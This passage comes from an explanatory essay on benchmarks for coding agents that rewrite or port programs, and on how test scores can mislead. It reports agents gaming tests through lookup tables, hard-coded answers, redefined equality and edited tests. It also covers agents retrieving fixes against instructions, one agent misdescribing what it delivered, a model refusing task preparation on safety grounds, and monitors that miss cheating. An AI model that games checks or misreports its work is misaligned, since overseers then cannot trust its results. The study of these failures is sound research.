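An agent this reliable would fully resolve only 29% of such programs, yet it would almost resolve practically all of them. Here is how the two scores change with the quality of the code:

| Chance of passing each test | Chance of passing all 1,244 | Chance of passing at least 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | Practically zero | 97% |
| 99% | 1 in 270,000 | Practically certain |
| 99.9% | 29% | Practically certain |
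| 99.99% | 88% | Practically certain |

The strict score therefore stays near zero until the code is very good and then rises steeply. The looser score rises much earlier but cannot distinguish code that fails one test in 100 from code that fails one in 10,000.

The formula assumes that tests pass or fail independently, but an agent that leaves out one command fails every test of that command. This concentrates failures in fewer programs, so more programs pass every test than the formula predicts from the same average pass rate. The number of tests also varies, from 224 for one program to 14,645 for another. If each test had an independent 99.9% chance of passing, an agent would pass every test for the first program 80% of the time and every test for the second about once in two million attempts.

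The strict score is closer to what a rewrite needs. By the 95% standard, Sumner could have merged the Rust version of Bun with about 3,000 tests failing. But the strict score counts a wrongly worded error message as heavily as lost data. Neither score shows how serious the failures are, so anyone planning to use the code has to look at which tests failed. The benchmark also does not measure speed, memory use or how easy the code would be to maintain.

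### Can an agent discover everything the tests check?

The agent that wrote the tests could read the source code, which the rebuilding agent cannot see. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that some tests therefore check behaviour that no agent could reasonably find. An extreme example would be a program that does something completely different when the user types a secret phrase. An agent could run that program for years without finding the phrase, so failing a test of that behaviour would not be evidence about its ability to write software.

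The essay gives a real example from seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. Two of its commands, including `kfreq`, appear in the hidden tests but not in the documentation the agent receives. Under the strict rule, an agent that never guesses their names cannot fully resolve seqtk, however well it rebuilds everything else.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues had considered this objection. They reply mainly that the agent can run the original program on any input, so it can observe any behaviour that a test checks. Finding unusual cases is part of the task, as it is for a programmer replacing a system that nobody has fully documented. They also checked all 200 tasks and found no tests that used undocumented commands or options.

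The seqtk example contradicts that last claim, so the check probably missed some cases. Running the program doesn't help much if the agent doesn't know that a command exists. But this objection applies only to particular tests, and GPT-5.5's success a week after launch showed that the benchmark as a whole isn't impossible. If only a few programs have undiscoverable commands, the highest achievable strict score is a little below 100%, and the looser score is barely affected. Undocumented commands could also give an advantage to a model that remembers seqtk's source code from its training data, because it would know what to try.

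One reader of the essay noticed that the benchmark ignored about 10% of the tests for one program because the original failed them, and took this as a sign of faulty tests. The benchmark was probably working as intended, since the researchers discard tests that the original does not pass every time. Another reader asked how well people would do. Nobody has measured this, though Yang, Lieret and colleagues guess that an average program would take a person or a team days, weeks or even months. In Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks* (2026), Yang admits to being unable to write FFmpeg from scratch in a month, but thinks a model might manage it.

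The essay suggests giving important tests more weight and telling the agent how many tests its code has failed. The second change would make the task easier and more like ordinary software work, where programmers usually have tests to run.

### More money and some visible tests

MirrorCode, from the research groups Epoch AI and METR, sets a similar but easier task. According to Epoch AI (2026), agents receive a program they can run, its documentation and a set of example tests, and their rewrite must pass hidden tests. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days on a single MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 led with a score of 56% when the full benchmark was released, though every model failed the most complex tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 had not fully resolved any tasks on ProgramBench.

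The choice of programs probably explains part of the difference. MirrorCode has only 25 programs, and for an early version its developers picked ones that seemed possible for a person to rebuild under similar conditions. The visible tests should also help, because a failing test gives an agent a reason to keep working.

The budgets also differ widely. Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per program on ProgramBench, while its successful attempt at one MirrorCode task cost $251 and took 14 hours. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that METR and Epoch AI estimate the same task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. For the current leaderboard, Epoch AI allows each attempt seven days and 10 billion tokens. That is about 14 times as many tokens as Bun's agents generated, although the two counts may not include the same kinds of token.

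A score on either benchmark therefore depends on the model's budget and the information it was given, as well as on the model itself. Someone who can supply good tests and spend several hundred dollars should expect better results than models achieved on ProgramBench.

### Zero2Repo: building from a written specification

Some rewrites start from a written description because there is no working program to copy. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero2Repo* in October 2026, with 17 tasks in six programming languages. The agent starts with an empty folder and two documents. One describes the required behaviour, including edge cases and failures, and the other fixes the interface, down to function names and error types. In one task, the agent has to write a parser for a configuration file format, and the user must be able to replace the function that reads decimal numbers without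 affecting whole numbers.

Language models wrote the documents and tests based on real open-source projects. Before releasing a task, the researchers confirmed that a version of the original program passed every test and that deliberately broken versions failed. Each agent had two hours and did not see the hidden tests. A task counted as solved only if the agent's program passed every test.

The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and agent harness once on each task. This table shows six of them, with the looser 95% score added for comparison:

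| Model and harness | Passed every test | Passed at least 95% | Cost of all 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with Codex | 15 | 17 | $81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with OpenCode | 14 | 16 | $196 |
| GPT-6 Astra with OpenCode | 12 | 17 | $81 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code | 11 | 17 | $178 |
| Gemini 4 Argon with OpenCode | 9 | 15 | $85 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with OpenCode | 7 | 12 | $3 |

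The top agent averaged 15 minutes and less than $5 per task. It narrowly failed two tasks, passing 505 of 507 tests on one and 308 of 320 on the other. The first four rows are almost indistinguishable by the looser score.

Agents passed every test in 44% of the 306 runs and at least 95% of the tests in 70% of the runs. In 51 runs, the agent produced nothing that the researchers could fully test, usually because it ran out of time or stopped without submitting its work. The only task that no agent solved was a set of navigation filters written in C.

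These scores are much higher than ProgramBench's, even though the agent cannot run the original program. The documents state what the tests will check, so the agent doesn't have to discover it. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that, when agents wrote tests, a good written specification mattered more than access to the original program. The programs are probably also easier.

Zero2Repo is too small to rank the best agents. With one run per task, a gap of one or two tasks could easily be luck. GPT-6 Astra solved three more tasks with Codex than with OpenCode, but the Codex run failed a task that the OpenCode run solved. The researchers left out Claude Fable 5.1 because it sometimes refused to continue on safety grounds while they were preparing the tasks.

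### RepoMod-Bench: translating between languages

An agent that ports a program has the most complete specification, because it can read the original code. In *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), agents translated 21 programs between languages, for example from C++ to Rust or from Go to Python. The programs ranged from 14 to 211,000 lines. All of them take commands or web requests, so the same 11,616 hidden tests could check both the originals and the translations.

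The researchers tried four combinations of model and harness, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and allowed up to four hours per program. Results depended heavily on size:

| Length of the original | Average share of tests passed | Attempts that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 91.3% | 10 of 12 |
| 10,000 to 50,000 lines | 66.9% | 5 of 24 |
| Over 50,000 lines | 15.3% | 0 of 48 |

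On the large programs, agents often stopped long before finishing. One agent translated Hugo, a website generator of 122,000 lines, into 1,059 lines and ended the session. For a task manager with more than 52 commands, agents typically wrote 10 to 12 of them.

Other programs had low scores but much smaller problems. One agent translated a tool that counts lines of code competently except for a mistake that made its counts wrong by one, and the translation failed 96% of the tests. The share of tests passed is therefore a poor measure of how much work remains. That translation and the 1,059-line version of Hugo both scored around 3%, but the translation needed one small correction while the Hugo version needed almost everything.

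Some languages also lack an equivalent for a feature the original program relied on. For example, Go and Rust accept slightly different text-search patterns, so a program that looks for leaked passwords can miss them after a translation that seems faithful.

The 15.3% figure is out of date as a measure of what agents can do. The models date from late 2025, and the agents worked for an average of 16 to 39 minutes per program, depending on the model and harness. A few months later, Sumner's agents ported a program more than twice as long as any in RepoMod-Bench. They had a newer model, far more time and money, a test suite they could run and Sumner's supervision. This suggests that size is less of an obstacle when somebody divides up the work and doesn't let the agents stop early. The RepoMod-Bench researchers work at Modelcode AI, a company that modernises old code, so they have some interest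 in showing that general-purpose agents struggle with that work.

In an early version of the experiment, Codex passed 99.5% of the tests on 10 programs but had translated only three of them. For five, it wrote a small program that ran the original, and for the other two it used code that someone else had written. The researchers then changed the instructions to forbid this.

### Solutions that agents looked up

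A basic weakness of benchmarks built from open-source software is that the original source code is usually on the internet. To measure how often agents take advantage of this, Yang, Lieret and colleagues repeated ProgramBench with internet access. The instructions still forbade looking up the source code, but reviewers flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of the programs, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21% and Gemini 3 Flash on 20%. Some agents downloaded the original project directly, and others got the code by installing the project as a package.

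The reviewers were nine language models that voted on each run, and for these three agents they disagreed on 40% to 57% of the programs. Some of those cases are hard to judge. For example, when one agent read the code of third-party libraries that the original program used, five of the nine reviewers called it cheating. The researchers decided it was simpler to cut off internet access. That may not be enough, because the ProgramBench team has since reported cheating by agents that had no internet access while they worked, according to Snorkel AI (2026).

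The same problem affects the most widely quoted coding scores, which come from the SWE-bench family. Its tasks ask an agent to fix a bug or add a feature in an existing project, so they are much smaller than a rewrite. The original SWE-bench contains 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these that people have checked.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. It had found that many of the tasks models still failed had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that models could reproduce some of the original fixes because they had seen them in training. Scores kept rising, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), now an archived page, lists a top score of 97% on 1 September. If some tests reject correct solutions, part of that 97% may come from models having memorized the answers those tests accept.

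NIST, the US standards agency, describes another way agents got the answers. They searched the project's Git history, which records every change, and found information about later versions of the code. Yang, Lieret and colleagues note that the benchmark's maintainers blocked this method in October 2025, and that fewer than 1% of the solutions in each of 20 recent submissions had used it.

SWE-bench Pro was meant to be harder, with tasks that models were less likely to have seen already. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro (Private Dataset)* explains that the public tasks come from projects whose licences restrict reuse, which should make them less likely to appear in training data. The licences don't stop an agent from looking up a fix during the test, however. Another set of tasks comes from companies' private code. When the benchmark was new, the best models solved about 23% of the public tasks.

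Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit in which the company Cursor used an agent to read the records of test runs. The agent concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. According to gmagazine, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor restricted its access to the internet and git history.

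The audit shows that the model often retrieved solutions, but the drop in its score suggests that it usually did not need to. If it retrieved 63% of its successful solutions, it solved about 55% of all the tasks that way. Its score fell by only 14 points when it could not look anything up, so unless something else changed, it could have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without retrieval. Some of the drop may also come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

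Cursor's coding tool competes with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, so the company has a reason to cast doubt on their scores. However, gmagazine reports that Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, dropped the most on SWE-bench Pro, by 20.7 points. Vaughan (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, describes independent work by researchers at three Chinese institutions, who found four ways that answers leaked to agents. After they closed these leaks in a corrected version of the benchmark, one of the top models lost 21.48 points.

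Scores also depend on the harness. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the smallest GPT-5.4 model solved 37.4% of the tasks with a basic harness and 52.1% with Codex. A difference that large could reverse the ranking of two models, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the harness and the restrictions on the agent.

### Solutions that agents remembered

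Cutting off internet access doesn't remove what a model learned in training. The source code of SQLite and FFmpeg has been public for many years, so a model may have seen it many times and could reproduce parts of it from memory instead of working out how the programs behave.

Yang, Lieret and colleagues tried to make memorised code less useful by requiring agents to use a different language from the original. Scores fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, rose by 4.2% for the three GPT models, and barely changed for the rest. These results are hard to interpret because the rule also pushed agents towards Python, which some may use better than other languages. Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain most of the results, though it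 may have helped.

Zero2Repo offers another clue. Its first 11 tasks come from well-known projects that models have very likely seen, and the other six from more obscure ones. The researchers changed the names in both groups, but a model could still recognise a familiar program from its behaviour. Adding up the published results for all 18 combinations gives:

| Tasks | Runs that passed every test |
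|---|---|
| 11 from well-known projects | 100 of 198 (51%) |
| 6 from less-known projects | 34 of 108 (31%) |

The less-known programs may just be harder, and one of them is the navigation task that no agent solved. Without that task, the success rate on less-known programs rises to 38%, still well below the rate on well-known ones. The best agent did almost as well on both groups, solving 10 of the 11 well-known programs and 5 of the 6 less-known ones. A company's private software is more like the less-known programs, since no model should have seen its code, so for most agents the lower rate is probably the better guide to how well they would replace it.

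## Code that passes the tests but misses the specification

A program can pass every test its developer has and still fail when people use it. When a coding agent wrote the program, there are three likely causes. Suppose users will sort numbers, names and dates, but every test is a short list of numbers:

| Cause | What the agent delivers |
|---|---|
| Incompleteness | A sort for all three kinds of data that fails on lists longer than 65,535 items |
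| Narrowing | A sort that handles only numbers, because no test contains a name or a date |
| Gaming | A table of the test lists and their sorted versions |

A program can pass every test but miss the specification because the agent tried to meet the specification and fell short (incomplete work), treated the tests as the specification (narrowed work), or looked for a way to pass the tests without doing the work (gaming). All three kinds of program get a perfect score, so telling them apart requires new tests, a look at the code or a record of what the agent did.

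Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for gaming, often for narrowing, and sometimes for incompleteness as well. NIST counts any solution that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, whatever the model understood. That definition is sensible for deciding whether a benchmark score is valid, but somebody deciding whether to give the agent another job needs to know the cause, because a more capable agent might leave less of the work incomplete and yet be no less likely to game the tests.

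### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's work. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking a single feature.

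The hidden tests, 93 per task on average, combine the same features. For a database, separate visible tests check that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test might do all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations to work, and the reference implementation passes both sets of tests. The score that matters is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

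In about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and the open-source agent OpenCode, most programs passed nearly all the visible tests, but many did much worse on the hidden tests. For Claude Code, the gap between the two averaged 43 to 48 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps in larger programs. The 90th-percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference version. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. However, length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to the gap in any single program.

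One explanation for the trend is that the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a suite with one test per feature checks a shrinking share of what can go wrong. The number of visible tests also barely grew with program size, from an average of 53 in the short tasks to 54 in the long ones. That is one test for every 96 lines of reference code in the short tasks and one for every 844 in the long ones. This thinner testing may explain some of the trend, and a developer who adds tests as a program grows might see a smaller effect.

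### A compiler that looked up its answers

In the most blatant case in SpecBench, Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, an established compiler, and stored their output in a 2,900-line table. Given a C program, Codex's "compiler" calculates a hash (a short fingerprint of the text), looks it up in the table and produces a program that prints the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

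Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The run used a search program called AIDE, which has the agent write many versions and selects those with the best scores on the visible tests. The agent wrote the table, but AIDE's selection rule chose it over the real compiler as the final product, just as an evolutionary search selects a program that exploits a flaw in its evaluator.

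### How much of the gap is gaming?

Zhao and colleagues treat any gap above zero as reward hacking, but their evidence suggests that most of it isn't deliberate. When they inspected programs by hand, they rarely found exploits like the lookup table. More often, an agent had written each feature as a separate piece that did not share information with the others. In one case that the researchers say was not deliberate, a database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table.

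A programmer who made no attempt to game the tests would also score lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, because the hidden tests are harder. If each feature of a program works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the program passes 90% of the tests that use one feature but only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of those that use three, a gap of 17 points. A lack of skill would also explain why weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones.

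Carlini's agents wrote a C compiler without seeing SpecBench's tests, so they cannot have gamed them. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from faulty programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them, such as one that gives a function too many arguments. The agents may have narrowed their work to the test suite they did use, which contained only valid programs.

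Zhao and colleagues also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. This should have closed the gap if agents were able to make the features work together but hadn't done so because the visible tests didn't require it. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three of them. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. In those cases, the agents probably could not make the features work together.

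The gap is therefore best read as a measure of how far a good score on the visible tests can mislead, whatever the cause. The exact figures are probably too pessimistic for current agents, because the experiments used older models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

### When the tested behaviour is in the wrong place

Hidden tests would not have exposed the failure in *Building to the Test*, a Microsoft experiment in which agents rebuilt a React data table in Angular. The specification required a reusable library, which is code that other programmers can use in their own applications. A library displays nothing by itself, so the 222 tests operated a demo application, which the agent also had to write to run them. The tests could not detect whether the demo used the library, so a demo could pass without it.

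The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot agent 18 times, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5, under three conditions. In one, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other two, they could run the tests any number of times but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. Only one of these two conditions included a warning in the instructions that described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal".

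| Condition | Tests passed, Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests passed, GPT-5.5 | Runs with tested behaviour only in the demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Tests, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Tests, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries, but these lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. The agents had checked their work with unit tests, which don't simulate a user clicking on a table or dragging its columns. One agent, whose library lacked 33 behaviours, considered testing in a browser but decided that its unit tests were enough.

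Agents given the tests scored almost perfectly, except for one that never ran them and scored 161. But in 7 of the 12 runs, some of the code that made the demo pass was in the demo rather than the library. A programmer who installed one of these libraries might find that it could not sort rows, or that it sorted them with code that no test had run.

The researchers examined four parts of each of the 12 programs: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around with the keyboard. Of these 48 parts, 8 had no working version in the library. Another 12 had one, but the demo contained its own copy and never called the library's.

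To confirm that the library code in those 12 cases was unused, the researchers replaced the body of the relevant function with code that does nothing, then reran the tests for that part. Column resizing had passed all 29 of its tests in one Claude run and one GPT-5.5 run. After the change, Claude's version passed only 17, so its demo did depend on the library. The GPT-5.5 version still passed all 29, because the tests had been running the demo's copy all along. The other 11 unused parts also kept their full scores. This is mutation testing with a very large planted fault, and tests that still pass do not check the disabled function.

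Most of this looks like agents narrowing the task to what the tests check. One GPT-5.5 agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". The agents' final messages are more troubling. Another GPT-5.5 agent put everything in one 1,758-line file, with no library, and then reported that it had delivered reusable parts for sorting, selecting and resizing. *Building to the Test* leaves open whether such agents knew they were misdescribing their work, but a user who relied on that message would have been wrong about what the agent had delivered.

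The experiment covers one task and one agent harness, so 7 in 12 is not a general rate. The agents with tests also worked much longer, which probably explains some of the difference in scores. Claude's runs took 65 to 221 minutes with the tests and 17 to 27 without. The researchers had to write the demos for the runs without tests afterwards, and small faults in those demos could have changed the scores by a few points.

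A developer could avoid this failure by writing the demo first and requiring the agent's library to work with it. The developer would then have to specify the library's interface down to the function names, as Zero2Repo does. Microsoft's agents, by contrast, could choose how other code would call their sorting and selection functions. The problem should be rarer when the tests run the same program that users receive, as Bun's tests did.

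### Impossible tests and ambiguous ones

Two experiments from 2025 tested whether agents deliberately game tests. One of them, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), changed the tests of existing benchmarks to contradict the specification. In some tasks, it altered one expected answer, for example requiring a function to return 3 when the specification called for 2. In others, it kept the correct test and added one that required a different answer for the same input. A program that follows the specification cannot pass these tests, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat. Agents had instructions not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

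On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with one altered answer, GPT-5 passed 76%. On 103 short contest-style problems altered in the same way, it passed 2.9%. Agents used four main methods:

| Method | How it gets past a contradictory test |
|---|---|
| Editing the test | Changes the expected answer |
| Redefining equality | Returns an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with |
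| Counting calls | Returns one answer the first time and another the second |
| Special cases | Recognises the test's input and returns the answer it wants |

Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used all four methods. A developer can detect edited tests by comparing the test files with the originals, but this won't catch the other three methods, which leave those files unchanged.

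Agents may behave differently when an honest solution exists. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 contest problems and test files that they could read and edit. On the 145 clear problems, Codex with GPT-5 wrote test answers into its code 0.7% of the time, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4 did so 2.1% of the time. Google's Gemini CLI never did, but it edited the test script once and, after passing the tests, deleted it five times, apparently to tidy up.

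The other nine problems were ambiguous, mainly because the tests accepted only one of several correct answers. One problem asked for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for one input the tests accepted only 20250126 and 1. Codex hard-coded the expected answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast suggests that agents game tests much more often when correct code won't pass. In a rewrite, faulty tests could therefore lead an agent to hard-code answers, as well as waste debugging time.

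Gaming the tests is sometimes hard to distinguish from honest effort. On 20.7% of the clear problems, Claude Code wrote what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution. One such program computed the answer for small inputs but printed 0 for large ones, with a comment that 0 was probably right for most of them. A user might accept that as a best effort if the agent mentioned it in its final message. Correcting a faulty test can also be right in ordinary work, though ImpossibleBench's instructions forbade it.

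### Cheating rates in late 2026

The models in those two experiments are now more than a year old. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published rates for current models across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The tracker covers agents in general, so the rates are not specific to coding.

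Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, tested agents in ten categories, including mathematics, board games and software. Each task made clear that the user expected honest work and left an opportunity to cheat. In the software tasks, the opportunity was a copy of the correct fix in the project's history. Four models, or close relatives of them, appear in both sets of results:

| Model | Gray Swan | CheatBench, all categories | CheatBench, software |
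|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (GPT-6 Astra in CheatBench) | 0.8% | 47% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% | 5% |

A model's cheating rate can vary widely between evaluations. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in most of Gray Swan's scenarios but looked for the existing fix in only 5% of CheatBench's software tasks. Low figures in the last column cover only one way to cheat, and an agent that never looks up a fix might still write test answers into its code. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planned.

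Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a study by the research organisation Transluce, which searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. A large port can involve thousands of agent sessions, which at that rate would produce dozens of serious cases.

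### Clearer instructions

The cheapest remedy is to tell the agent what to do when the tests and the specification disagree. Zhong and colleagues compared loose instructions, which only forbade changing the tests, with strict ones that told the agent to stop and explain any faulty test and not to bend the code to pass it. They also tried adding a way out. An agent that found an error in the task could submit a phrase asking for human help, which ended the session. These are the cheating rates on tasks with contradictory tests:

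| Change | Model and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose to strict instructions | GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Loose to strict instructions | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Loose to strict instructions | Claude Opus 4.1, SWE-bench | 55% | 50% |
| Adding a way to ask for help | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| Adding a way to ask for help | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

Strict instructions nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but reduced it much less on real projects, where letting the agent give up helped far more. This option had little effect on Claude Opus 4.1. It also slightly lowered the number of ordinary tasks that agents solved, presumably because some gave up too soon.

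General appeals to honesty are less reliable. Rogero reproduces a 2025 experiment by METR in which an agent cheated in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% when the prompt included "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. In Phan and colleagues' tests of newer models, reminders often reduced cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to submit its own work. Giving an agent a specific alternative to cheating is probably better than telling it to be honest.

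### Hiding the tests

Hiding the tests prevents an agent from hard-coding the answers. When Zhong and colleagues hid them, the cheating rate fell almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they had less information to work from. Giving agents read-only access restored their performance on ordinary tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, though they could still redefine equality to make wrong outputs pass or write special cases for the tested inputs.

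A common compromise, which SpecBench uses, is to show the agent some tests and keep others for a final check. But a failed hidden test doesn't prove that the agent cheated. In EvilGenie, 14 programs passed every visible test and failed a hidden one. Gabor and colleagues judged 7 to be reward hacking, 3 to be heuristic solutions and 4 to be honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The hidden tests also missed three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions to the clear problems, because the hidden and visible tests came from the same set and had the same weaknesses.

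In a rewrite, a developer can create hidden tests with little effort by running the old and new programs on fresh inputs and comparing their outputs. The new program must not have access to the old one, or it could pass by running the old program, as some translations in RepoMod-Bench did.

### Model judges

A second language model can check for cheating by reading the finished code or the full record of the agent's actions. On EvilGenie's clear problems, a GPT-5 judge caught every known case of cheating and raised one false alarm. People reviewed the programs that at least one method had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so the results could omit cheating that every method missed.

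Judges catch less of the cheating in larger projects. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, judges caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. One SWE-bench task was to make the Django web framework stop relying on an outdated name for a database setting, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and described this as backward compatibility. The judge, Claude Opus 4, accepted the explanation. Newer judges may do better, although they will also be checking the work of newer agents.

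False alarms matter too, because most runs are honest. Gabor and colleagues quote METR's results for GPT-5, which cheated in 18 of 789 runs. The automatic monitor missed 16.7% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest runs:

18 × 0.833 ≈ 15 real cases caught

771 × 0.046 ≈ 35 false alarms

Only about 3 in 10 flags were correct. The flags are still useful because a person can review 50 runs much faster than 789, but a flag from the judge is not enough reason on its own to reject an agent's work.

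Asking the agent about its own conduct works less well. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that models in security tests did not reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents review their own progress for signs of reward hacking whenever their score improved. The share of runs that raised the visible score without any real improvement fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on one set of optimisation tasks, but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on another.

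Developers also need to be careful about using a judge's verdicts to train a model. Rogero notes that when training penalises signs of cheating in a model's written reasoning, the model can learn to leave them out and keep cheating.

### Reading the code and switching it off

Nobody is likely to read every line of a port the size of Bun, so reviewers usually start with results that look too good. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how its staff read the o3 runs with unusually high scores and, where they found cheating, read every run of that task. They found far more cases this way, because many attempts to cheat had failed and left the agent with an ordinary score. A developer who discovers one gamed test should therefore check the rest of that agent's work, including the parts that didn't score well.

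Switching off code, as the Microsoft researchers did, requires much less reading. A script can disable one function at a time and rerun the tests. If the results don't change, the function needs a closer look, because it may be unused or may do something the tests never check. In a large port, this would mainly take computer time.

Disabling a piece of code shows only whether the tests depend on it, so the method works best alongside hidden tests. If the lookup table in SpecBench's fake compiler were disabled, nearly every visible test would fail and the table would look essential, but a hidden test would expose it. In Microsoft's experiment, switching off one function showed that the library was unused, which more tests of the demo could not have shown.

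## Proving that new code meets its specification

Even hidden tests try only some of the possible inputs. *Formal verification* means writing a computer-checked proof that a program satisfies a mathematically stated specification on every input the specification describes. Such proofs used to take experts so long that hardly anyone wrote them for ordinary software, but agents can now write many of them in minutes.

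### Binary search, step by step

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle item and discarding the half that can't contain the value. To find 12 in the list 2, 5, 8, 12, 16, it looks at 8, discards everything up to there, and then finds 12. Here it is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Search(a: array<int>, key: int) returns (i: int)
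  requires forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < a.Length ==> a[p] <= a[q]
  ensures i >= 0 ==> i < a.Length && a[i] == key
  ensures i < 0 ==> forall p :: 0 <= p < a.Length ==> a[p] != key
{
  var low, high := 0, a.Length - 1;
  while low <= high
    invariant 0 <= low <= high + 1 <= a.Length
    invariant forall p :: 0 <= p < low ==> a[p] < key
    invariant forall p :: high < p < a.Length ==> key < a[p]
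  {
    var mid := (low + high) / 2;
    if a[mid] < key { low := mid + 1; }
    else if a[mid] > key { high := mid - 1; }
    else { return mid; }
  }
  return -1;
}
```

A *precondition* is what the caller must guarantee. Here, the `requires` line means that the list must be in order. A *postcondition* is what the program guarantees in return. The two `ensures` lines mean that if the result is zero or more, the key is at that position, and if it is negative, the key is not in the list.

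The loop runs more times on longer lists, so a proof cannot follow every pass separately. It relies instead on a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first pass and still true after each one. In this program, everything before `low` is smaller than the key and everything after `high` is larger. The proof then has four steps:

1. At the start, `low` is the first position and `high` is the last. Nothing lies outside them, so the invariant is true.
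2. If the middle item is smaller than the key, so is everything before it, because the list is sorted. Moving `low` just past the middle keeps the invariant true. The same argument works in reverse for `high`.
3. If the loop ends without finding the key, `low` has passed `high`. Every item is then either too small or too large, so the key is not in the list.
4. Each pass shortens the stretch between `low` and `high`, so the loop must end.

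The proof does not depend on the list's length or contents, so it covers every sorted list. Dafny turns each step into a formula and gives it to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that would make the formula false. If the programmer leaves out the invariants, Dafny reports that it could not prove the postcondition.

### The midpoint that overflowed

Steps 2 and 4 assume that `mid` lies between `low` and `high`. That is true in Dafny, whose integers have no upper limit, but an ordinary Java integer can't go above 2,147,483,647, so the midpoint calculation can overflow. Jon Bentley proved a binary search correct and tested it in his textbook *Programming Pearls*. Bloch used the same midpoint calculation in the binary search he wrote for Java's standard library, where the bug went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke somebody's program (Bloch, 2006, *Extra, Extra*).

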